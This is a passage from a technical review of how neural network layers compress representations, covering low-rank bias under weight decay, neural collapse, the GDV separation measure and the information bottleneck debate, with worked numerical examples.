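Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, study the solution with the smallest weights. They compare two sizes of a weight matrix, its largest singular value and its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The two are equal only if the matrix has rank 1. Suppose a network of k layers fits a dataset with one non-negative output, and none of its matrices has a Frobenius norm above B. In the smallest-weight network of L layers, where L is larger than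 k, they prove that

average of (largest singular value / Frobenius norm) ≥ (1/B)^(k/L).

If B is 10 and k is 3, the average ratio is at least 0.79 in a network of 30 layers and 0.98 in one of 300.

The reason is similar to Jacot's. A few layers can compute the output, and the others only need to pass on a single number, which takes a weight norm of about 1 per layer. The layers' largest singular values also have to average at least 1, or the signal would fade before it reached the output. This leaves little of the norm for other directions. With two classes, the output can be positive or negative, and a rectified linear unit can't pass on a negative number. The network therefore needs two neurons to carry the output, and the guarantee weakens to roughly two directions. In both cases the network has a single output, so the theorems do not apply to an autoencoder, which has to reproduce many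 numbers.

Patel and Shwartz Ziv turn these results into limits on local rank. By the same chain-rule argument that Feng and colleagues used, a layer's local rank can't exceed the rank of its weight matrix. At least one layer must do as well as the average in the theorem. For two classes and great depth, they conclude that in some layer

local rank ≤ 2σ² / ε²,

where σ is the largest singular value of the layer's weights and ε is the threshold for the local rank.

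This limit on the local rank can be weak. If σ is 1 and the threshold ε is 0.5, the local rank is at most 8. But if ε is 0.1, the limit is 200, which is the full width of the tested layers. The proof works only when ε is below some unspecified value, so it may not cover the larger values that would make the limit useful. It also doesn't identify which layer the limit applies to.

Their measurements show more compression than the theorem guarantees. They trained a three-layer network on artificial data with 100 inputs and two outputs, and a four-layer network on MNIST. Each hidden layer had 200 neurons. Late in training, the local rank fell in every layer of both networks. This is good evidence that training with targets can compress layers of constant width. But the theorem covers only one layer of a much deeper network at a global optimum, so it can't explain the result.

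Timor and colleagues also prove that training does not always find a low-rank solution. They consider a network with two hidden rectified linear units, trained on two examples whose inputs point more than 90 degrees apart but not in opposite directions. A network with a rank-1 first layer can fit both examples perfectly, with the two neurons' weights pointing in exactly opposite directions and each neuron responding to one input. But training from small weights with very small steps never reaches this solution. Once a neuron responds to only one input, its weights move only along that input's direction, and the two inputs are not opposite each other. Of 288 runs, 79 reached almost zero error, and all 79 had a rank-2 first layer with neither direction close to vanishing. Earlier work found that linear networks of the same shape tend towards low rank.

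### Low rank against neural collapse

In a classifier with K classes, neural collapse would also lower the dimension, because all the examples of a class would move to one point. But it keeps the class means equally spaced, which takes K − 1 directions, or K in models where the means are perpendicular. If weight decay in deep networks favours as few directions as possible, it conflicts with neural collapse.

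Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, show that neural collapse is not always optimal. They analyse the last few layers of a classifier and treat the representations entering these layers as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any representation. With ten classes, neural collapse needs ten directions in every layer because the class means are perpendicular. But each class can instead activate a different pair of neurons, and five neurons provide ten such pairs. The intermediate layers then need only five directions, and the non-linear function in the last hidden layer expands these to ten so that the network can identify each class. With 46 neurons, the same method covers 1,035 classes.

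Súkeník and colleagues prove that this solution has a lower loss than neural collapse if there are at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes. Moving each class to a single point still reduces the rank, so only the equal spacing stops being optimal. They then attached several fully connected layers to a ResNet and measured the rank of the ten class means in those layers.

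| Experiment | Rank of the class means (neural collapse would give 10) |
|---|---|
| Free representations, 4 layers | 5 to 8 |
| CIFAR-10, penalty only on the added layers and their input | 5 to 6 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary weight decay | 8 to 9 |
| MNIST, ordinary weight decay | 5 to 7 |

The results with ordinary weight decay came from training with a strong penalty. When the representations were free variables, weaker weight decay and wider layers led to higher ranks, and training with very wide layers often ended in neural collapse, even though that solution had a higher loss. Extra width changed which solution training found without limiting what the network could represent.

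Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extend the result to the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use. They argue that neural collapse still often occurs because more solutions have it, even though other solutions have a lower loss.

Most of these results compare ideal solutions without showing that training reaches them. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent with weight decay moves the representations of each class towards a single point. The proof requires a network that ends in at least two linear layers, has at least as many neurons in its first layer as there are training examples, and never increases in width from the second layer on. Weight decay balances neighbouring linear layers, so that each layer produces activity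 almost only in directions to which the next layer responds. If the final outputs for a class are nearly identical, the representations just before them must therefore be nearly identical too. The class means also become perpendicular as the number of linear layers grows, but this requires a solution that is nearly optimal or stable at large learning rates.

This disagreement doesn't much affect the question of compression, because a layer with hundreds of neurons loses most of its dimensions whether ten classes end up in five directions or ten. But in both solutions the labels determine which examples are merged, and an autoencoder has no labels.

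### Networks with skip connections

In ResNets and transformers, each block of layers adds its output to its input. Such a block can pass on every dimension with all its weights at zero, so weight decay doesn't penalise copying. Jacot's original argument from weight decay therefore gives no reason to expect the middle layers of a language model to compress.

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, finds that a preference for low rank can return through the matrices at the two ends, which carry the data into and out of the blocks. He calculates the cost for linear networks of infinite depth, using λ for the weight of the penalty on the blocks relative to the penalty on the ends. If each block has two layers, a singular value s costs

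s if s ≤ λ, and λ(1 + ln(s/λ)) if s > λ.

With λ = 10, the penalty for a direction of strength 10 is 20 times the penalty for one of strength 0.5. With λ = 0.001, it is only 1.4 times as large, so removing the weak direction reduces the total penalty almost as much as removing the strong one. When λ is small enough, non-linear ResNets are also biased towards a low bottleneck rank.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, reach the opposite conclusion about rank under a different penalty. They prove that the best solution approaches full neural collapse as depth grows, provided that each block has one layer (in a transformer, one layer in the block's fully connected part). For example, a network that has to multiply a number by eᵃ can have each of its L blocks multiply it by about 1 + a/L, which takes a weight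 of a/L. The squared weights then add up to a²/L, which for a = 2 is 0.4 with ten blocks and 0.04 with a hundred. A deep enough network can therefore move every example to its ideal position with almost no penalty on its weights, so it gains nothing by using fewer directions than neural collapse does.

The two results are compatible. Súkeník and colleagues leave the input matrix out of the penalty, whereas Boix-Adsera includes it. For one-layer blocks, he also multiplies the penalty by the depth so that it does not vanish. So whether a deep residual network favours the lowest possible rank depends on which weights the penalty covers and how strong it is.

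Súkeník and colleagues also trained ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks and a width of 64 on images and film reviews, and deeper networks came closer to neural collapse. But the fully connected part of a standard transformer block has two layers, so the penalty for moving the data doesn't vanish as depth grows. For these networks, the proof works only if the penalty on the inner layers weakens with depth. With a constant penalty, the best solution for some datasets never reaches neural collapse, and its structure is still unknown.

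## Whether compression separates the classes

Whether losing dimensions separates the classes depends on which directions shrink. The participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension can't measure this separation, because neither uses the class labels. The 2019 conjecture links fewer dimensions directly to a lower GDV, so testing it means comparing the number of dimensions with the GDV.

### How the GDV works

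The GDV compares distances within classes with distances between classes. Schilling and colleagues first rescale every neuron so that, over the whole dataset, its activation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one half:

s = (x − μ) / (2σ),

where μ and σ are the neuron's original mean and standard deviation. They then calculate the average distance between two points of the same class, and the average distance between two points of different classes. For a layer of D neurons,

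GDV = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √D.

Distances between points with D equally scaled coordinates grow as √D, so dividing by √D makes wide and narrow layers comparable.

If the labels are random, the two averages are equal and the GDV is 0. For two round clusters in a plane, Schilling and colleagues obtained −0.72 when the centres were five standard deviations apart along each axis, and −0.14 when they were one standard deviation apart. With two equally large classes, the GDV reaches −1 only if each class shrinks to a single point.

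With ten equally large classes, the score can't fall below about −0.75. The rescaling fixes the average squared distance between two random points at D/2, and nine tenths of random pairs come from different classes, so the average squared distance between classes is at most 10/9 of D/2, or 5D/9. The square root of 5/9 is about 0.75. A score of −0.4 for ten digits is therefore more than halfway to complete separation.

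### Equal compression, different separation

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and the dataset has two classes of equal size. One neuron carries the label, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The remaining 99 carry independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The next layer also has 100 neurons, but many of them copy the same signal.

| What the 100 neurons carry | Participation ratio | GDV |
|---|---|---|
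| Label in 1, separate noise in 99 | 100 | −0.007 |
| Label in 50, separate noise in 50 | 3.9 | −0.37 |
| Label in all 100 | 1 | −1 |
| Label in 1, one noise signal in 50, separate noise in 49 | 3.9 | −0.008 |
| One noise signal in all 100 | 1 | 0 |

In the original layer, each noise neuron adds 1/2 on average to the squared distance between two points, so the average squared distance within a class is 49.5. Points of different classes also differ by 1 on the label neuron, which raises their average to 50.5. The GDV is therefore (√49.5 − √50.5)/10, or −0.007. With 50 copies of the label, the average squared distances are 25 within classes and 75 between them, so the GDV is (5 − 8.66)/10, or −0.37.

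Copying a noise signal into 50 neurons lowers the participation ratio by exactly the same amount but leaves the GDV almost unchanged. Copying it into all 100 neurons erases the label. The same fall in dimension can therefore separate the classes almost completely, leave their separation almost unchanged, or make them indistinguishable, depending on what the layer discards.

A classifier could use the label neuron to make no mistakes in the original layer, even though the layer's GDV is close to zero. The GDV mainly reflects how much of a layer's variation follows the classes, not whether the layer contains the class information. It also depends on how many neurons repeat that information. Schilling and colleagues report that the GDV stays the same when data move into a space with more dimensions, but they tested this on data with two coordinates that separated the classes equally well, and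 added dimensions by copying one of them. Adding 49 copies of the label neuron to the original 100 neurons would change the GDV from −0.007 to −0.24.

*Classification at the Accuracy Limit* uses two overlapping clusters, centred to the left and right of the origin, to show that the effect of compression on accuracy depends on which information is lost. The best possible classifier is right about 69% of the time. Replacing each coordinate with its sign reduces the dataset to four points, but the accuracy stays at 69% because the sign still distinguishes left from right. Replacing each coordinate with its cosine keeps a continuous range of values but erases that distinction, and the accuracy drops to 50%. No transformation can raise the accuracy above 69%, since points of different classes that coincide will still coincide afterwards. A layer can only lose class information or rearrange it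 so that later layers can use it more easily.

Compression by random layers doesn't seem to improve class separation. In Huang's calculations, random layers of constant width usually lower the participation ratio. Schilling and colleagues applied random square matrices to 10,000 artificial datasets with 2 to 10 dimensions, and the average GDV got slightly worse, from −0.115 to about −0.107. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Huang's theory assumes very wide layers.

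Multiplying every coordinate by ten and then applying the logistic function σ improved the GDV by 0.031 on average. This pushes most values close to 0 or 1, which reduces the differences between values on the same side of zero. The neurons of a Boltzmann machine use the same function, so large weights might separate classes in a deep belief network even if no direction in the data is lost.

### Training without labels

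In Schilling and colleagues' deep belief network, the GDV fell for about thirty layers, then slowly rose. It started lower and fell more steeply for the digits 0, 1 and 6 than for 4, 7 and 9, which look more alike. Training without labels thus seems to have amplified differences already visible in the pixels.

The researchers also made a typical image of each digit from each layer. They took a layer's average response to a test image, set the most active tenth of the neurons to one and the rest to zero, and ran this pattern back down to the pixels. They then averaged the results over many images of the same digit. These averages were blurry for layers 1 and 5, clear at around layer 30 and blurry again beyond it.

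They suspect that the last layers merge the classes again, and report as support that the final rise in the GDV disappeared when the network handled only some of the digits. But one of the groups they tested was 4, 7 and 9, the digits that should merge most easily. A participation ratio that keeps falling after layer 30 while the GDV rises would be better evidence that compression has gone too far.

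Schilling and colleagues also trained 15-layer stacked autoencoders, including one with 100 neurons in every hidden layer. This setup is closer to the conjecture than those in most later experiments, but the researchers reported the scores only as a graph and did not measure dimension.

*Classification at the Accuracy Limit* gives numbers for an autoencoder, though one with narrowing layers, and compares it with a classifier whose layers matched the autoencoder's in width. The researchers used MNIST and 30-second brain recordings from 68 sleeping people. A specialist had sorted the recordings into five sleep stages, and each entered the network as the strengths of 784 frequencies.

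| Layer | MNIST, autoencoder | MNIST, classifier | Sleep, autoencoder | Sleep, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, 784 numbers | −0.061 | −0.061 | −0.035 | −0.035 |
| 128 neurons | −0.115 | −0.174 | −0.037 | −0.096 |
| 64 neurons | −0.122 | −0.250 | −0.041 | −0.122 |
| 16 neurons | −0.137 | −0.300 | −0.036 | −0.181 |

On MNIST, the autoencoder achieved about a third of the classifier's improvement without labels. Most of this came from its first layer, and narrowing the network from 128 neurons to 16 added little. On the sleep data, the 16-neuron code separated the stages no better than the input, although it was 49 times narrower. Specialists agree on only 70 to 80% of sleep stages, so unreliable labels may have lowered the scores. But the classifier reached −0.181 with the same labels, so the recordings contained enough information to separate the stages better than the autoencoder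 did.

One possible reason is that reconstruction favours the directions with the most variance, and the classes may differ along other directions. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested this in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, using TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs. They removed some principal components from every image and trained a classifier on what was left. The classifier was right on 45% of the test images when it was given the leading components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and on 55% when it was given the trailing components, which held only 20%.

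Autoencoders learn these trailing components last. The CIFAR autoencoder in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) made its largest errors in fine detail, even though its first two hidden layers were wider than the input. (Its code was about half as wide.)

How much compression without labels helps classification depends on the images. Balestriero and LeCun show that, in a linear network, reconstruction and classification lead to the same k-dimensional code only if the k strongest directions in the images match those in the labels. For images without a background, reconstruction and classification agreed well even when the code had only a fifth as many dimensions as the input. For TinyImagenet, agreement rose only in proportion to the number of dimensions in the code. MNIST digits have blank backgrounds, so the conjecture comes from a dataset on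 which compression without labels is unusually likely to help.

Two autoencoders can reconstruct images very well, with the same error, and still differ greatly in how well their codes suit classification. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and in each pair one network also learned to predict the labels. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

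Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding Gaussian noise to the input of a linear autoencoder does not change the best linear classifier trained on its code. The same kind of noise lowered the participation ratio of linear denoisers from 33 to 10, so dimension can fall sharply without affecting linear classification. Hiding random patches of the image can bring the goals of reconstruction and classification closer together, but the best patch size varies between datasets, and for some datasets hiding anything larger than single pixels does harm.

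### Training with labels

Training with labels separates the classes much more strongly, even when all the layers have the same width. Schilling and colleagues trained classifiers with 15 hidden layers of 256 neurons, and others whose layers narrowed from 256 neurons to 116. The GDV followed almost the same curve in both. It began to fall at the first layer on MNIST, after two layers on Fashion-MNIST and after five on CIFAR-10. It then fell quickly for about five layers, to around −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 respectively.

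Before the fall, the classes were sometimes more mixed in the first layers than in the raw pixels. Schilling and colleagues call this an energy barrier. It resembles the early rise in intrinsic dimension in other image classifiers, but Schilling and colleagues did not measure intrinsic dimension in these networks, so the two effects may not occur in the same layers.

CIFAR-10 networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve, with the shallower ones stopping earlier along it. In the journal version, Schilling and colleagues add that each layer's final GDV hardly depends on the random starting weights. This suggests that the curve depends on the data and the training method.

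The separation does not necessarily extend to other classes. When Schilling and colleagues passed photographs from another collection, Caltech-101, through a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the GDV did not show its usual rapid fall and dropped sharply only in the second-to-last layer.

Classes aren't always most compact at the end of training. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 20 hidden neurons to sort 8,192 MNIST images into two classes. For about the first 12 to 15 passes through the data, each class became more compact and the two moved apart. Then both trends reversed, although the classes remained more compact and farther apart than before training.

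At the turning point, the network still misclassified about 800 images. When Ciceri and colleagues retrained the network without these images, the groups no longer re-expanded. Removing the same number of random images did not prevent the re-expansion. Apparently, the network could fit the difficult images only by separating the rest less well.

### Neural collapse

The clearest case of classes tightening comes from classifiers that continue training after they label every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase in three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets. In the last hidden layer, each class tightened around its mean and the class means became equally spaced, which are the defining features of neural collapse. The class means also became equally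 far from the overall mean, and the output weights for each class lined up with its mean. The networks increasingly assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. This is the widest angle that all pairs of means can share.

Papyan and colleagues tracked the tightening with the statistic

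Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C.

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the points around their own class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The symbol † stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and leaves the others at zero. The statistic therefore adds up the ratio of within-class to between-class variance over the directions in which the class means differ.

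As a result, the statistic can't show on its own that a layer has lost dimensions. In the 100-neuron example, it is zero for both the original layer and the layer with 100 copies of the label, provided there are enough data for the noise to average out, even though their participation ratios are 100 and 1 respectively. The 99 noise neurons don't affect the statistic because they don't help to distinguish the class means.

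Papyan and colleagues measured neural collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which stronger collapse coincided with worse test performance.

### Tightening from layer to layer

Neural collapse describes the last hidden layer, but the tightening can build up gradually. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, prove this for linear classifiers whose hidden layers are all as wide as the input. Their measure of compression is

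C = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B),

the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them. It includes every direction, so in the 100-neuron example it falls from 99 to 1 to 0 as more neurons copy the label.

The theorem assumes that all the training inputs have nearly unit length and are nearly perpendicular to each other. It also assumes that training has found the smallest overall matrix that fits the labels and has spread it evenly over the layers. If a class has n examples, each one extends only about 1/√n in the direction of its class mean. To turn this into an output of 1, the whole network must amplify that direction by √n, and each of its L layers contributes a factor of n^(1/(2L)). In most other directions, the weights stay close to their small starting size, ε. Each layer therefore multiplies C by roughly

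ε² / n^(1/L).

With 100 examples per class, six layers and ε = 0.3, this is 0.09/2.15, or about 0.04. Each layer reduces the variance within classes, relative to the variance between them, by a factor of about 24, without any change in width.

Wang and colleagues also show that the class means are nearly perpendicular in every layer, but this adds little because they assume nearly perpendicular inputs, which already make the class means nearly perpendicular at the start. A linear network can't separate classes that a flat boundary couldn't already separate in the input, so the theorem explains how classes become tighter but not how a network separates such classes.

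Their experiments suggest that the network separates the classes before it compresses the data. In an eight-layer network of rectified linear units trained on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier could already label almost all the training images correctly from the early layers. The rank of the representations fell in the later layers. The researchers then replaced the last five layers with linear ones and found the same pattern.

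The network made the classes linearly separable while their representations still had a high rank, and compressed them only afterwards. This order differs from the one the conjecture suggests, and it means that compression did not make the classes linearly separable in this network. The later compression can still lower the GDV, because the GDV measures how far apart the classes are relative to their spread.

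### Compressing each class but not the whole dataset

A low overall dimension may even be the wrong goal. Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet*, propose that a good representation should make each class compact while spreading out the dataset as a whole. They measure this with the coding rate, which is roughly the number of bits per example needed to record the representations with an error of no more than ε. For m examples in a layer of D neurons,

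R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (D / (mε²)) ZZᵀ),

where each column of Z is the representation of one example. The rate reduction is the coding rate of the whole dataset minus the average coding rate of its classes, weighted by their size.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, two equally large classes and representations of length 1, and that ε² is 0.1.

| Arrangement | Rate of the whole | Average rate of the classes | Rate reduction |
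|---|---|---|---|
| Each class at one point, the two points perpendicular | 4.39 | 2.68 | 1.71 |
| Each class spread over two directions of its own | 6.92 | 4.39 | 2.53 |
| Both classes spread over all four directions | 6.92 | 6.92 | 0 |

The best of these arrangements gives each class two directions of its own. Chan and colleagues prove more generally that, if the layer has enough neurons and ε is small enough, rate reduction is highest when the classes lie in perpendicular subspaces, each with as many dimensions as the designer allows. Neural collapse is not optimal by this measure, because it also makes the whole dataset compact.

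The GDV ranks the first two arrangements in the opposite order. It is −1 when each class sits at a single point, if the two silent neurons are excluded from the calculation. It is only −0.10 when each class has its points at +1 and −1 along its own two axes. A flat boundary can't separate these spread-out classes either, because both surround the origin, but the active pair of neurons still identifies a point's class. Collapsing each class to a point is better if only the class matters, but it loses the differences within each class, such as the slant of a digit, that the spread-out arrangement preserves.

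Chan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with this objective, and the networks used more than ten dimensions for each class. Classes can therefore be strongly separated even when each one uses many dimensions. This result may not apply to ordinary networks, because the training explicitly rewarded the spread and used the labels to decide which points belonged together.

### When separation needs more dimensions

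Classes sometimes become separable only when a layer adds dimensions. Suppose a neuron's value x is between −1 and 1 for one class and outside that range for the other, so no single threshold separates them. If the next layer has two neurons, with values x and x², the line x² = 1 separates the classes. The points now lie on a curve in a plane, so they span two linear dimensions instead of one, but their intrinsic dimension is still 1.

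A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the general effect. If N points in d dimensions have no special alignment, the share of all possible two-class labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

(1 / 2^(N−1)) · Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d,

for d up to N − 1. For 20 points, this is 0.04% in two dimensions, 50% in nine and 100% in nineteen. Most of these labellings are meaningless, so high dimension makes random classes separable too. But it also means that a layer which compresses its data before the classes are untangled can make the remaining task harder.

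Manifold capacity extends this idea from single points to whole classes. Each class forms a cloud of points, and the capacity is the largest number of clouds per neuron that a flat boundary can usually separate when they are randomly divided into two groups. For single points, the limit is about two per neuron in a large layer. It is lower for clouds, because the boundary must not cut through any of them, and it falls further as the clouds become wider or spread in more directions. Compressing each class therefore increases the capacity, but confining the whole dataset to fewer dimensions reduces it. Ciceri and colleagues cite earlier work in which training greatly reduced the dimension and width of the class clouds in deep convolutional networks.

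Some classes are impossible to separate in a narrow network of any depth. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) consider two classes that form interlocking rings in three-dimensional space. A flat boundary can separate the rings only after they are unlinked. Ren and Lim prove that a standard network with three neurons per layer can't unlink them if its activation function is monotonic, as rectified linear and sigmoid functions are.

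The proof follows the rings through each step of the network. An invertible weight matrix stretches and turns the space, which leaves the rings linked. A weight matrix that is not invertible flattens the space, which forces the linked rings to intersect. The activation function preserves or reverses the order of the values on each axis, so it can't unlink the rings without making them intersect. Where the rings intersect, points of different classes have the same representation, and no later layer can separate them.

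Ren and Lim trained such networks on thickened rings, with 30 random starts at each depth. Networks of rectified linear units never exceeded 92.8% accuracy. Residual networks of the same width reached 100% in their best runs, because adding a block's input to its output lets them compute |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x), which folds the space. Attention can also fold the space, as can activation functions that both rise and fall. Adding one neuron per layer also removes the obstruction.

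It is less clear how often this matters for real images. Ren and Lim projected CIFAR-10 onto three principal components and found links between many pairs of classes. Classifiers confused linked pairs more often (a correlation of 0.48), but Ren and Lim stress that this correlation does not establish a cause. Classes that are linked in the three-dimensional projection also may not be linked in the original 3,072-dimensional pixel space.

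For closed surfaces of dimensions m and n, the theorem applies in a space of m + n + 1 dimensions. Facco and colleagues estimated that handwritten 2s occupy about 13 dimensions, so two digit classes of that dimension could be linked in 27 dimensions but not in 500. If a layer of 500 neurons compressed them into a flat 27-dimensional slice, later layers of the same width could still use the other 473 directions to separate them. A network with 27 neurons per layer might never separate them. Constant width could therefore help to separate classes even when the representations occupy few dimensions.

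## Compression measured as mutual information

In the best-known theory linking compression to generalisation, compression means a reduction in information rather than in dimensions. According to this theory, a network does well on new data because its layers discard details of the input that don't help to predict the label. Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether this happens, and much of the argument is about how to measure it.

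### Bits instead of dimensions

Mutual information is the amount one learns about one variable by observing another. For an input X and its representation T, it is

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [p(x,t) / (p(x)p(t))] = H(X) − H(X|T),

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs and representations. H(X) is the uncertainty about the input beforehand, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once one has seen the representation. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If 4,096 inputs are equally likely, H(X) is 12 bits. A layer that gives every input its own representation carries all 12 bits, while a layer that merges the inputs into 64 equal groups carries 6.

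An invertible transformation never changes mutual information, even if it lowers the participation ratio. A layer also cannot recover information about the input that an earlier layer lost. I(X;T) can therefore only fall or stay the same from one layer to the next, whereas the participation ratio can also rise.

Tishby and two colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to define the best representation for a task. Given an input X and a label Y, it is the representation that minimises

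I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalises information about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. A larger β makes it worth keeping more detail about the input to improve the prediction.

### Fitting and compression

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) claimed that ordinary training moves networks toward this goal even though the training objective doesn't include it. They trained small networks on an artificial task with two labels and 4,096 possible inputs, each a list of 12 binary digits. The inputs fell into 64 groups, and the group alone determined how likely each label was, so an ideal layer could discard at least 6 of the 12 bits. The hidden layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2 and used tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. To measure information, they divided this range into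 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical.

Training had two phases in all 50 networks. For about the first 350 passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of passes, they slowly lost information about the input. The change came when the average gradient became small compared with its variation from batch to batch. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that the weights then wander almost at random among settings with a low training error, and that this motion removes information about the input. They believed that the resulting compression is largely why deep networks don't overfit. According to *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), the theory implies that one bit of compression reduces the error on new data as much as doubling the training set.

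Some of their own results fit this account poorly. When the networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed most of the overfitting to it. In the networks with four or more hidden layers, the first hidden layer kept all its information about the input. It was the only hidden layer as wide as the input, and so the closest to the layers in the 2019 conjecture. (They add that every hidden layer eventually compresses if training lasts long enough.)

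### Why the true information does not change

Suppose a neuron computes tanh(x) for an input x that can take any real value. Anyone who knew the activation exactly could work out x exactly, and writing x down exactly would take infinitely many digits. The mutual information between x and the activation is therefore infinite, and it stays infinite however training changes the weights.

For a finite set of inputs, the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations is finite but constant. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a layer of tanh neurons gives different inputs different activations for almost any choice of weights, even if the layer is narrow. Every layer in the 2017 experiment therefore kept all 12 bits of information about the input throughout training, and only the estimate made by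 grouping activations into bins fell. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimates approached 12 bits. Rectified linear units are a partial exception, because they can output zero for many different inputs.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019, first presented in 2018) explains the rise and fall of the binned information with a single tanh neuron. Its input is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and its activation falls into one of 30 bins. With a weight of 0.01, all activations lie in the two bins next to zero, which gives 1 bit. With a weight of 1, they spread over all the bins and give 4.9 bits. With a weight of 100, nearly all of them lie close to −1 or 1, and the information falls back to just over 1 bit. If the weight grows during training, the measured information rises and then falls, even though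 the neuron's output always determines its input exactly.

A rectified linear unit's output has no upper limit, so its binned information keeps growing with the weight. Saxe and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment with these units and found no compression phase in any layer that used them. On MNIST, using a different estimator, they again found compression with tanh. The network with rectified linear units showed compression only in its final layer, where the neurons had S-shaped activation functions.

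They also tested whether the randomness of training batches causes compression. Networks that used the whole training set at every step compressed about as much as those that used random batches, so this randomness could not be the main reason. Deep linear networks did not compress in the setting they examined, and whether a network compressed did not determine whether it generalised. However, one experiment supports part of the original intuition. When some of the inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about those inputs, even while their total information about the input increased. This loss happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

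### Binned information as a measure of clustering

Binning acts much like noise, because both make nearby activations indistinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore added a small amount of Gaussian noise to each hidden neuron as part of the network itself, which makes the mutual information finite and meaningful. The noise had little effect on accuracy on MNIST, where their network made about 50 validation errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

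In such a network, the mutual information is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups one can still tell apart through the noise. For example, a neuron with four equally likely inputs, three from one class and one from the other, carries 2 bits if all four activations are far apart. If training moves the three activations of the first class so close together that the noise hides their differences, the neuron carries 0.81 bits.

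Goldfeld and colleagues found that the information tracked this clustering during training, whether the information rose or fell. In ordinary networks without noise, the binned information also tracked the clustering. The 2017 experiment had thus detected a real but geometric change. Goldfeld and colleagues also present evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

Measuring mutual information accurately is only practical for small layers, because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In one example, guaranteeing that the error was modest would have taken four billion samples. The researchers used four million, after checking that more samples did not change the estimate.

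### The case for the bottleneck theory

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already discussed the problem of noise in their 2017 paper. They argued that some noise is necessary, since mutual information cannot otherwise distinguish a simple rule from a complicated one. They proposed treating the outputs of the neurons' S-shaped activation functions as probabilities. This is a reasonable way to define a finite quantity, but their networks did not draw random values from these probabilities, so the noise was still an assumption of the analysis.

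In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) estimated mutual information with methods that adapt to the network's activity, and found compression even with activation functions that do not level off. Weight decay increased compression considerably. But the amount of compression varied greatly with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was positively correlated with generalisation.

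In his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Shwartz-Ziv again defended the two phases. He also studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which formulas replace the uncertain estimates of mutual information, and found that compressing the input contributed to generalisation. However, this result covers only an idealised family of networks.

The evidence from more realistic networks is mixed. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites later work that found compression consistently only in the output layer. The output layer of a classifier is usually narrow and trained directly on the labels, so compression there is weak evidence that wide hidden layers compress. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck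 Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the objective in terms of synergy, the predictive power that inputs have together but not separately. It reports clear compression phases where the standard version shows none, but it measures a different quantity.

### The same dimension with different information

Even where noise makes mutual information finite, it does not measure dimension. Suppose a layer's representations form a Gaussian cloud with variance λᵢ along its i-th principal component, and noise of variance s is added in every direction. Then

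I(X;T) = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + λᵢ/s).

If a layer's activations have variance 1 in each of ten directions and the noise has variance 0.01, the activations carry 5 × log₂ 101, or about 33, bits of information. Dividing all the activations by ten reduces their variance to 0.01 and the information to 5 bits, but they still vary equally in ten directions.

| Representation, with noise of variance 0.01 | Participation ratio | Mutual information |
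|---|---|---|
| 10 directions of variance 1 | 10 | 33 bits |
| 10 directions of variance 0.01 | 10 | 5 bits |
| 100 directions of variance 0.01 | 100 | 50 bits |
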